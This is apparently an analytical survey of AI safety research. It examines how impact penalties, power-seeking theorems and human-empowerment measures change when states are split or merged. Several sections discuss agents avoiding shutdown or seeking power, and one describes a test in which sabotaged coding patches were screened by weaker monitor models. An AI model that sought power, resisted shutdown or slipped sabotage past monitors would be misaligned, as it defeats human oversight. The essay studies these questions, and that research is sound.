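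In the ten-state version, the left door puts the fork, the right hall and six bays out of reach, for a penalty of 8/10. The right door still puts three states out of reach, so its penalty is 3/10. The two versions are bisimilar, but the doors were tied before and the penalty now strongly favours the garage. With $n$ bays the penalties are $(n+2)/(n+4)$ for the left door and $3/(n+4)$ for the right, so a modeller can bring the first as close to 1 and the second as close to 0 as they like by adding bays. Dividing the garden into six flower beds instead would produce the opposite preference.

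This can change what the robot does. Suppose the left door gives a task reward of 0.1. In the five-state version, the robot goes left for any $\beta$ because the penalties for the two doors are equal. In the ten-state version, it goes right whenever $\beta$ is above 0.2. The penalties at the next step don't affect this choice because they are the same for the garden and a bay, at 4/5 in the smaller version and 9/10 in the larger one.

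The result also depends on whether the robot can choose among the copies. Suppose every button in the right hall now leads to each of the six bays with probability 1/6. This house is still bisimilar to the five-state one. From the fork, the reachability of each bay is 1/6, so losing all six counts as losing one state, and the penalty is 3/10 for either door.

| Description of the house | Left door | Right door |
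|---|---|---|
| Five states | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Ten states, the robot picks its bay | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| Ten states, chance picks the bay | 3/10 | 3/10 |

The last version merely halves the penalties, and a designer could correct for that by doubling $\beta$.

Unreachability doesn't average over states, but it can also change when states are split or merged, because its target is a single state. Suppose a car starts in bay 1 of another garage. It can drive out to the street, but a barrier sends every returning car to bay 2, from which it can drive out again. If the two bays are copies, merging them leaves only a garage state and a street state. The car can then always return to the garage, so the penalty for driving out is 0. Without merging, the car can never return to bay 1, so the penalty is 1.

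Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, since people value access to some states much more than to others. Dividing the garage's weight of 1/5 equally among the six bays only partly fixes the house example. The penalty is again 3/5 for both doors when the robot picks its bay, but when chance picks the bay, the penalty is about 0.43 for the left door and 0.6 for the right. A robot parked in bay 3 is also penalized for losing access to the other five bays, although the bays don't differ in any way that matters.

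A complete repair has to change the targets as well as the weights. The penalty would have one target for each bisimulation class, so it would measure how well the robot can reach the garage as a whole rather than each bay. The induction for labelled sets then guarantees the same reachability in every equivalent description, and the penalty for each door is 3/5 in all three versions. To use this penalty, someone must first decide which differences make two states distinct.

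### Counting future tasks

Krakovna's group later derived a similar penalty from a simpler idea. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for being able to complete a future task, drawn at random when the current one ends:

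$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s).$$

Task $i$ is to reach a goal state, $V_i^*(s)$ is the agent's optimal value for that task, and $F(i)$ is the probability of drawing it. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. This approach replaces the problem of defining side effects with the easier one of defining possible future tasks. The paper defines them by making every state an equally likely goal, so $F(i)=1/|S|$.

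That choice makes the sum depend on the number of states again. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the sum is about 2/5 in either hall of the five-state house, because the robot can still reach two of five goals. In the ten-state house it is 2/10 in the left hall but 7/10 in the right hall, where the robot can still reach the hall itself and any of the six bays.

This basic version also gives an agent a reason to interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat the food on a table, the agent can keep more tasks possible by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by giving credit for a future task only to the extent that an agent following the baseline policy could also complete it. They prove that in deterministic environments the corrected reward never favours departing from the baseline when there is no task to do, and that it then produces the same incentives as relative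 reachability. It therefore depends in the same way on how a modeller splits the states. A modeller who kept the same five tasks for the ten-state house, with "reach the garage" as a single task, would avoid the problem.

### When AUP treats copies alike

The AUP formula doesn't include the number of states, so it looks less vulnerable. Suppose each auxiliary reward $r_i$ is equal in bisimilar states. Then any bisimulation of the original environment is still a bisimulation when $r_i$ replaces the task reward, since the transitions haven't changed and the new rewards match. Bisimilar states therefore have the same $V_i$ and $Q_i$, by the same induction as for the task reward. If the new description also preserves the no-op, every term in the penalty and the scaling factor keeps its value. Ravindran's result that homomorphisms preserve optimal action values extends this to descriptions that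 recode the actions.

The argument covers a wider family. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility as weighted sums,

$$d(s;s')=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big),$$

where each $x$ is a source of value, such as a reward or a state to reach. Any such penalty is invariant if its sources treat copies alike and the modeller carries the weights along. Relative reachability meets neither condition, because "reach bay 3" is one of its sources and it recomputes the weight $1/|S|$ for each description.

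AUP doesn't meet the first condition either in the experiments of Turner and colleagues. They drew each auxiliary reward at random from $[0,1]^S$, so every state gets its own number between 0 and 1. If we draw new rewards this way for the ten-state house, the six bays get six different numbers, and the robot can pick the bay with the highest number.

When $\gamma$ is close to 1 and all values are multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the value of a position is the reward of the best place where the robot can end up. The highest of $n$ independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages $n/(n+1)$, so the average value is 1/2 for a single garage and 6/7 for the best of six bays. The penalty for a door is the average loss of value compared with the fork.

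| | Garden | Garage | Fork | Penalty, left door | Penalty, right door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five states | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Ten states, new rewards | 1/2 | 6/7 | 7/8 | 3/8 | 1/56 |

In the ten-state house, the penalty for the left door is 21 times the penalty for the right one, compared with 8/3 times under relative reachability. AUP's scaling factor can't restore the tie because it divides both penalties at the fork by the same number. The factor is meant to handle a different kind of redescription, a change in the units of the auxiliary rewards. If we instead draw the rewards once for the five-state house and give all six bays the garage's reward, the penalty is 1/6 for both doors in either version of the house.

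Elsewhere, Turner and colleagues reject empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future observations, partly because it depends on how the actions are encoded. In their grids, AUP seemed to need few auxiliary rewards. They used 30 by default, but five random ones were enough to avoid the side effect in one test. They take this as evidence that the optimal values of most rewards rise and fall together. If so, it hardly matters which rewards the designer draws for a given set of states. But the calculation for the house averages over all draws, so drawing more rewards would only make the bias towards the garage more reliable.

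### Auxiliary rewards from a learned encoding

Random rewards over raw states also become impractical in large environments, where an agent can't learn to pursue them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extends AUP from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and its side effects are the changes it makes to green cells that the reward ignores.

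The team used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the team used the frames it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each frame and then reconstructs it. This autoencoder compressed each frame to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second condition replaced the autoencoder with a random projection of a downsampled frame. The comparison is useful because the source of the auxiliary reward changed while the penalty formula and the environments stayed the same. The figures are relative to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

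| Task | AUP with the learned encoding | AUP with a random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy | 28% of PPO's side effects | As many as DQN, another unpenalised algorithm |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About as many as PPO |
| Creating cells, more green cells present | 63%, with less reward | Slightly worse on both counts |
| Creating cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39%, with 111% of the reward | 52%, with about the same reward as AUP |

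The choice of encoding mattered a lot on some tasks and less on others. Turner and colleagues were surprised that the projection did well on the last task and that four or eight auxiliary rewards brought no clear benefit over one. Encodings with more dimensions usually led to more side effects, probably because the agent had more trouble learning to pursue the resulting rewards.

The experiment doesn't strictly test invariance, since nobody checked whether the two encodings treat bisimilar states alike. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct pictures, so it may give different numbers to two frames that differ only in appearance, or similar numbers to two frames with very different futures. The autoencoder's success here suggests that an auxiliary reward can be useful without respecting bisimulation exactly, at least in a game where disturbing a pattern tends to interfere with many goals.

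### Scores from overseers

A recent generalisation drops the requirement that the auxiliary quantities be values of rewards at all. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let a panel of overseers score each action an AI agent proposes. The overseers can be smaller models, simple checks or anything else that outputs a number. If $q_i(s,a)$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, the agent chooses the action that maximises

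$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $U$ measures how useful the agent considers the action. Nobody has to guess the weight $\lambda_t$. After each step the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and sets $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$, so it becomes more cautious after a violation and relaxes after safe steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss can't exceed the target $\alpha$, provided that the default action is safe and every other action has a positive penalty.

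In one test, a coding agent tried to fix 300 real software issues, and its most thorough patch had a 50% chance of carrying instructions to insert a security hole. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch. With a target of 5%, the system deployed a sabotaged patch in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues. Always choosing the least thorough patch solved 12.0% with no sabotage, while always choosing the most thorough solved 29.0% with sabotage in 55.0% of cases. In a text-based game with a target of 10%, the agent's rate of ethical violations was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty.

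Calibration corrects for changes in the scale of the penalties. If a new description doubles every penalty, the controller settles on a smaller $\lambda_t$ and the long-run limit on losses stays the same. But calibration can't undo the change if a new description reverses which of two actions has the larger penalty. The limit would still hold, though the agent might do less useful work to meet it.

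Whether the penalties themselves change depends on the overseers. In the coding test, they were told to flag anything suspicious or inconsistent with the style of the codebase. Two patches that behave identically can therefore receive different scores because one has unusual formatting. A designer may well want this departure from invariance, since odd style can be a clue to sabotage that a reviewer would otherwise miss.

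An overseer that treats equivalent actions alike can violate a condition of the proof. If two buttons have exactly the same effect and one is the default, the other has a penalty of zero, which the theorem does not allow. This is harmless as long as the loss and $U$ are also equal for the two buttons.

### Turner's demand and Krakovna's proposal

Alexander Turner (TurnTrout online), who developed AUP, made invariance an explicit requirement in 2018. In a list of desiderata for impact measures, forum members' term for these penalties, Turner asked that a measure be independent of ontology, the set of things that make up the world in a model. An agent that represents its perceptions differently but does the same things should calculate roughly the same impact. Turner also required a measure to be "value-agnostic", so that it would still work if attempts to teach the agent human values failed.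 In 2020, Turner withdrew support for grading measures by this list.

In one thought experiment against relative reachability, Turner imagined an agent that can either rotate a distant shell of stars that nobody will ever visit or ruin the Earth except for what the agent itself needs. The rotation makes every state with the old star positions unreachable, so relative reachability gives it the maximum penalty, though it makes no difference to anyone. In the terms used here, the star positions split each state into copies. Merging these copies would reduce the rotation's penalty to zero, but the formula provides no reason to merge them.

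In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) proposed instead that an event has an impact on people when it changes how well they can get what they want, and that changes in the world matter only through this. For example, a $20,000 bonus feels equally important to someone who knows about quarks and to someone who doesn't. Turner added that the ontology must let people represent what they care about, so it can't treat everything as a single state.

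Krakovna made a more precise proposal of this kind in an earlier exchange with Turner and the researcher Rohin Shah. It uses the coarsest grouping of states that never merges two states with different true rewards. A measure defined on this grouping can keep its value in every finer description. If people care whether a room has a vase but not about the vase's colour, then splitting "vase" into "blue vase" and "green vase" leaves a reward for vases unchanged. This also works for relative reachability if its targets can be sets of states, such as "any vase". But if a designer starts from the finer description and draws rewards at random, blue and green vases will get different rewards.

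This is nearly the quotient described earlier, but it separates states only by reward, and two states with the same reward can have different futures. Suppose the true reward in the five-state house is 1 per step in the garden and 0 elsewhere. Grouping by reward alone leaves two groups, the garden and everything else. Whether the robot can reach the garden depends on whether it is at the fork or in the right hall, but both are now in the same group. The proposal therefore needs the coarsest grouping that keeps states with different rewards apart and is also a bisimulation.

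That grouping has four states, since the right hall merges with the garage. Relative reachability now gives the left door a penalty of 2/4, because the robot can no longer reach the fork or the garage side, and the right door a penalty of 3/4, because it can no longer reach the fork, the left hall or the garden. The right door is now worse, which makes sense if people value the garden. If they valued the garage instead, the left hall would merge with the garden and the left door's penalty would be 3/4. The two cases have the same house and formula and differ only in the true reward.

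### A bucket of water

This dependence on the true reward is a problem because the penalty was meant to work without it. Krakovna raised this objection herself in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019). Invariance holds across descriptions consistent with the true human reward, and a designer who doesn't know that reward can't be sure the description in use is one of them.

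Armstrong's post describes a robot whose fastest route leads through a shallow pool, with a bucket of water at the edge. The robot can save time by kicking the bucket into the pool. Whether it can undo this depends on what people care about. If they want a bucket of water, it can refill the bucket from the pool. If they need the exact balance of salts for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, nobody can restore it. Armstrong argues that human preferences alone determine whether kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required.

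Bisimulation can separate some of these cases with little information about values. In the comments, Donald Hobson suggests that a small change matters when it has large later consequences, for instance if slightly different water would make a nuclear reactor explode. Bisimulation captures this, because two buckets that lead to differently labelled outcomes are not bisimilar even if they look identical now. A label for "reactor intact" is therefore enough to distinguish the reactor's water from ordinary water, without labelling the salts. The bath water may have no distinctive consequences, in which case only a label marking it as special can distinguish it from other water.

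Turner replied that AUP doesn't need to settle such questions. Kicking the bucket changes the attainable value of most rewards a little, so an AUP agent would walk around it, and the detour would do no great harm. Armstrong answered that almost every action is irreversible by some standard. An agent that avoids everything that could do great harm under some reward will do nothing, so it has to be willing to kick some buckets. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, thought that AUP might get the balance right by itself. Few rewards depend on particular atoms, and for most rewards that need the contents of the bucket, the loss is about the cost of recreating them. AUP would then protect an expensive mixture more than tap water, without any information about human preferences. But this depends on how the designer samples the rewards, since almost all rewards sampled over raw states would depend on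 particular atoms.

### Air molecules and butterfly effects

This was Krakovna's main worry about applying such penalties to the real world, where a random reward over physical states would mostly favour particular arrangements of air molecules. In the house example, if the air in the garden and in the garage can each be in a million states, which change at random from step to step, then over a long stay the robot gets the average of a million random numbers in either place. This average is always very close to 1/2, and the average penalty for each door therefore falls from 1/6 to about 0.00016. If the robot could control the air, it would have a million options in each place, and the comparison would depend on the exact numbers of molecular states instead of on anything people care about.

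One remedy is to limit what the agent perceives, so that all arrangements of air look the same to it. But Krakovna pointed out that such an agent couldn't detect poisonous gas.

Turner replied that outside small models AUP would use rewards over the agent's observations, so it wouldn't respond to differences that the agent can't observe. The encoding still matters, but the sensors now determine it instead of the state space. A sharper camera can produce more distinct images of the same garage, so a designer who draws rewards at random over images will get different rewards.

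Turner also expected the choice of auxiliary rewards to hardly matter for a very capable agent. Resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal, so even arbitrary rewards would produce a penalty for taking over the world. Turner suggested that a single reward for remaining switched on might be enough. This reward depends only on the label "off", so the penalty is invariant. But the penalty is also zero for both doors of the house, and would be zero for breaking a vase if that didn't affect the agent's chance of staying on. It would then guard against attempts to gain power or avoid shutdown, but not against side effects in the ordinary sense.

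Merging copies doesn't help with butterfly effects. If a robot takes a different route to work, it may delay some people by a few seconds, so that they meet other partners and have different children. Any reasonable description distinguishes between worlds with different people. Krakovna noted that humans ignore these effects because they can't predict them. But a penalty that ignored them could give a more capable agent a reason to cause harm through such effects. Giving the agent a weaker model of the future might avoid this, but would make the agent less useful.

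### How much a penalty must know about values

Shah strongly suspected, without offering a proof, that no impact measure could be objective, safe and useful at once. Here "objective" means independent of human values, "safe" means that the measure prevents every catastrophe, and "useful" means that the agent can still do worthwhile work. One example was an AI that defeats the best human players at Go. This would have been a catastrophe if people had valued human superiority at the game above all else, and only human values show that it wasn't. Turner answered that sweeping impossibility claims had already held the field back, and that AUP, then about two months old, had overcome several problems that people had thought insoluble.

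Part of Shah's suspicion follows from the earlier result that a measure that uses only the transitions can't be both informative and invariant under bisimulation. Turner's two 2018 requirements, independence from values and independence from representation, therefore can't both hold in their strictest form unless the measure is trivial.

A designer still needs much less than a full account of human values. The labels "garden" and "garage" are enough to fix the penalties for both doors at 3/5 without ranking the two places. One commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* also thought that errors would be less dangerous here, because an agent that maximises a slightly wrong reward may cause a catastrophe, whereas a slightly wrong set of auxiliary rewards may still discourage one. Armstrong and Krakovna ended their exchange agreeing that a penalty needs some information about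 human preferences but not all of it. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this information could enter through the choice of representation, through weights on the reachable options, or both. She was unsure how much easier this would be than learning human values in general, but thought it might help to have an explicit low-impact term in the reward that people could inspect.

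## Power measures that count goals, states or actions

AUP uses random rewards to measure how an action changes what an agent can do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used them to predict what an agent will do if nobody knows its goal. They proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that this often means avoiding shutdown. A claim about "most" reward functions requires a way of counting them, and the count depends on how the modeller has divided the environment into states.

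### POWER

The theory starts with an MDP that has no rewards and a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions, each of which gives every state a number. The POWER of a state is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

This is the average optimal value of the state with two corrections. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

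If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the POWER of each position in the house is the value already calculated for AUP's random rewards. Both halls have POWER 1/2 in the five-state version, so neither door leads to more POWER than the other. In the ten-state version, the right hall has POWER 6/7 and the left hall still has 1/2. The highest possible POWER also grows with the number of states, because it is the average of the highest reward among all states.

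### Why most rewards favour more options

POWER also depends on $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ always puts the only reward on the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore make claims about most distributions. A distribution's *orbit* is the set of all distributions that result from permuting which states get which rewards. A comparison holds "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many distributions as its reverse does.

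The proof swaps the left hall with the right hall and the garden with bay 3 in the ten-state house. Suppose some reward function makes the left door strictly better. After the swapped states exchange rewards, going right to bay 3 is worth what going left was worth before, and going left is worth what going right to bay 3 was worth before, which was less. The right door is now strictly better. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so each reward function that favors the left door is paired with a different one that favors the right. In every orbit, therefore, at least as many reward functions favor the right door as the left.

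The right door can win because five bays are left over after the swap. Of the ten reward functions that give 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, seven favour the right door. Two favour the left door, because they reward the left hall or the garden, and the one that rewards the fork favours neither. In the five-state house, two such functions favour each door and the swap works in both directions, so the doors tie in every orbit.

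The theory is invariant under isomorphism. An orbit already contains every permutation of the rewards, so renaming states only changes the order in which we list its members. Splitting a state, however, changes the number of permutations.

If the bay is chosen at random, the theorem no longer applies, because no swap turns the certainty of reaching the garden into a 1/6 chance of reaching each bay. The votes also conflict, because the right door still wins by seven to two when one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, but the left door wins by the same margin when one state has 0 and the rest have 1. The three bisimilar versions of the house therefore give a tie, a preference for the right door, and no general verdict. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy.

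### One "off" state or ninety-one

The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to $\gamma=1$. Only where these agents end up matters to them. If such an agent can reach at least three states in which it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make the agent end up somewhere else. Models often represent shutdown as a single terminal state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, one of their examples, moving towards a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while moving away keeps thousands of other endings within reach.

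An agent chooses once among ten absorbing states, one of which is "off". If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" is best for 1 reward function in 10. Another modeller might record "off" as 91 copies, perhaps because the log includes where the robot parked its arm. The agent then chooses among 100 states, and one of the copies is best for 91 reward functions in 100.

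Both results agree with the theorem that average-optimal agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of resting places if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. When there is one "off" state, the nine other states form the larger set, but when there are 91, the "off" states do. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour shutdown. The agent still probably won't end up in any particular state, but we can no longer infer from this whether it will shut down.

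If the agent has one "off" action and chance determines the position of the arm, the reward for switching off is the average of 91 draws. This average is almost always near the middle of the range, while the best of nine other states usually has a much higher reward.

| How the model records "off" | Share of reward functions for which "off" is best |
|---|---|
| One state | 10% |
| 91 copies, the agent picks one | 91% |
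| 91 copies, chance picks one | about 0.2% |
| 91 copies that always share one reward | 10% |

The last row shows that nothing changes if the modeller carries the rewards over from the ten-state description, whether the agent or chance picks the copy.

The Pac-Man example already has this ambiguity. The "game over" state shows the final board, so dying in two different places leads to two different terminal states. A model that stored only the words "game over" would have fewer terminal states for dying, and a larger majority of goals would favor avoiding death.

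### What could justify one count over another

The theorem permutes rewards over a given set of states, so someone has already decided what counts as a separate state. Its assumptions don't favour ten states over a hundred. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues point out that "most" gives equal weight to every member of an orbit, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. This caveat is about how to weight a given list of reward functions, and the length of that list is a further choice.

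Bisimulation doesn't provide the missing count either. The theorem is about MDPs without rewards. If these also have no labels, all their states are bisimilar and merge into one. If the only labels are "on" and "off", the nine "on" states in the example merge, and "off" is best for half of all reward functions. To get 1 in 10, the modeller needs a reason to distinguish the nine states from one another without also distinguishing the positions of the robot's arm.

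Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that assigns each possible world a random number for how much it desires that world. The numbers are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same average. Given any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they lead to. Given three or more, it is biased towards those that leave less to chance, if the numbers follow a normal distribution. It also tends to make choices that allow more choices later, and in many cases it tends to preserve its own desires.

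Gallow thinks worlds should record what the agent does as well as what results. An agent that loves calculating digits of π might object to taking a break, even if the break brought it more resources. Gallow calls decisions described this way "grand world" decisions, and says that many formal treatments, including Turner and colleagues', use "small worlds" instead. In a grand world decision, two buttons with the same effect lead to different worlds, because the agent might care which one it pressed.

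This is a coherent reason to reject merging, but it gives no rule for when to stop dividing. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by $\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$, where $P(W)$ is the probability that the action leads to world $W$. The measure is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.10 for an "off" action with 91 equally likely copies, so recording the arm's position is enough to make switching off count as highly uncertain. As the number of copies grows, the share of reward functions that favour switching off falls towards 1/512. Gallow proves that no action in a choice among ten can have a lower probability of being favoured.

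The bias towards more choices also depends on how the environment is described. In Gallow's example, the agent can take each day's prize or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting, so a randomly motivated agent will probably wait. Gallow stipulates that the worlds record only the agent's choices and the prize it receives. If the agent could also choose among 91 wrappings for the first prize, and the worlds recorded the wrapping, 91 of the 100 plans would take that prize on the first day.

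Gallow concludes that the biases exist but only weakly support predictions of catastrophe. A preference for having more choices is different from a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can accept a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of its plans begin with roulette, so a preference for more choices favors roulette despite the risk of death. An action can also be more likely than each alternative and still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

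### Random goals and designed goals

Another criticism is that nobody will pick an agent's goal at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality". Turner and colleagues' theorem shows that permuting a desirable reward function produces many undesirable ones. According to Thorstad, this implies at most that designers should use some judgement, whereas we want to know what will happen once they do.

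Thorstad also objects that such theorems often treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Even a theorem that counted reward functions in a perfectly invariant way would leave the gap between the first claim and the third.

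Turner and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they agree that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, citing an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. But the examples so far involve mild errors, often in very simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that the errors would become catastrophic in systems that understand what people want. Counting states can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which goals training produces.

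*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that claims like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One candidate is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. For a single goal that treats copies alike, this definition gives the same answer in every equivalent description, because the probability of reaching a whole class of copies doesn't change. The choice of description becomes a problem only when we count how many goals an action promotes.

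A general theorem explains why no definition of "a random goal" will remove the trouble. Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, study rules that turn information into probabilities, such as treating all possibilities as equally likely unless there is evidence to the contrary. They ask which rules give the same answer when someone describes the same situation in a different vocabulary, for example by dividing one possibility into several. They prove that if a rule does this and also ignores irrelevant information, it is "essentially entailment". Given information that doesn't mention probabilities, the rule can place no tighter limits on the probability of a statement than logic does.

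In the shutdown example, the only information is that the agent has some goal and can reach certain states, which neither implies nor rules out that "off" is best. A fully representation-independent rule can therefore only place the probability between 0 and 1. The more specific answers of 10%, 50% and 91% each depend on an additional assumption about which possibilities to treat alike.

Halpern and Koller suggest keeping probabilities but requiring invariance only under a limited class of changes. They construct inference rules that achieve this by starting from suitable prior probabilities. Counting permutations also meets this limited requirement, since it is invariant under renaming but not under splitting. A designer who wants invariance under more changes can fix a distribution over goals in one description and carry it over to the others. The designer then needs a basis for that distribution,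 such as evidence about the goals a training method tends to produce, which Thorstad finds missing.

### Measuring what a person can do

Some researchers want AI systems to protect human power, so they need a measure of it that works without knowing what a person wants. The oldest candidate is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel that carries information from a person's actions $a$ to the resulting states $s'$, and measures the channel's capacity:

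$$\mathfrak E=\max_{p(a)} I(a;s').$$

Here $I(a;s')$ is the *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that the resulting state provides about the action. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about.

Empowerment ignores copies that chance chooses. Suppose we split each resulting state into copies, and let $c$ be the copy that occurs. The information then divides into two parts,

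$$I(a;s',c)=I(a;s')+I(a;c\mid s').$$

If the copy is picked at random and the person's action doesn't affect the pick, then $c$ gives no further information about the action and the last term is zero. If the person can choose the copy, the last term can be positive, which increases empowerment. For example, replacing a single outcome with four copies that the person can choose between raises empowerment from 0 to 2 bits.

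*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) proves related results for a version of empowerment that uses whole policies instead of single actions. If every policy reaches two states in the same proportion, a network trained to maximise empowerment can give them the same "backward" representation, which encodes how the agent could have got there. This merges chance copies, but also states that are not bisimilar. In one example, a door is open or locked with equal probability. The agent reaches both situations in the same way, so they share a backward representation, although the open door allows much more control over the future. A separate "forward" representation distinguishes them.

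Bastankhah and colleagues also show that empowerment stays the same when two buttons swap functions, as when one version of a game uses "A" to jump and another uses "B". Duplicating a button doesn't change empowerment either, since it adds no new outcome. *Conservative Agency* criticised empowerment for depending on how actions are encoded, but that criticism doesn't apply to these two kinds of recoding.

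Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals. In their proposal, a robot has a model of how people would behave if they had various goals, but no beliefs about which goals they actually have. A goal $g$ is a set of states, and $C^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person reaches it from state $s$. The person's power, in bits, is

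$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms. One axiom requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be above 1, so that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose only between two coin tosses. They suggest $\zeta=2$, which treats control by the person and control by chance symmetrically. With this value, someone who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and someone for whom chance picks among $k$ equally likely outcomes has $-\log_2 k$ bits.

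The formula needs a list of goals, and Heitzig and Potham worry about where it comes from. Some goals may appear on the list in many more variations than others, or be much broader, and this could distort the measure or allow someone to manipulate it. In an appendix they therefore consider making each state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. With some simplifying assumptions, power then follows a recursion:

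$$2^{I(s)}=1+\gamma_h^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\text{ the person aims for }s')^{\zeta}\;2^{I(s')}.$$

The 1 stands for the present state, which is a goal the person has already reached, and $\gamma_h$ is the person's discount factor. A terminal state has no successors, so its power is $\log_2 1=0$.

Suppose a single terminal state follows the current state, $\zeta=2$, and $\gamma_h$ is close to 1. The sum is $1+1=2$, so power is 1 bit. If we split the terminal state into four copies and one is picked at random, each contributes $(1/4)^2$, so the sum is $1+4/16=1.25$ and power falls to 0.32 bits. If the person picks the copy, the sum is $1+4=5$ and power rises to 2.32 bits.

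| What follows the present state | Empowerment | Power with every state a goal |
|---|---|---|
| One terminal state | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Four copies, chance picks one | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Four copies, the person picks one | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Two different terminal states, the person picks one | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

Making each state a goal therefore moves the problem from the list of goals to the list of states. A robot that uses either measure to increase human power would offer someone four identical doors rather than two that lead to different places.

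The sensitivity to chance copies comes from the exponent. With $\zeta=1$, four chance copies would contribute $4\times 1/4=1$ and power would stay at 1 bit, but the formula would then violate the axiom about coin tosses. So a measure of this form that uses every state as a goal can't both penalise real uncertainty and ignore uncertainty about details that don't matter, because nothing in the formula distinguishes those details from the ones that do.

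Extra detail does less harm if the modeller adds it everywhere, because under another axiom power adds up across independent parts of the world. If every state also records the result of an irrelevant coin toss, and each goal includes a result for the coin, a person loses 1 bit of power in every state, so the ranking of their options stays the same. The ranking can change if the modeller describes some options in more detail than others.

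Uneven detail also matters when a robot weighs several people's interests. Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers $I_h$ into a total, $-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, which gives priority to people with little power. With $\xi=1$, a person with one possible future adds 0.5 to the sum, which the robot tries to keep low. If the model splits that future into four copies, the person adds 0.8 when chance picks the copy and 0.2 when the person can choose it. The robot might therefore give someone extra help merely because its model describes that person's surroundings in more detail.

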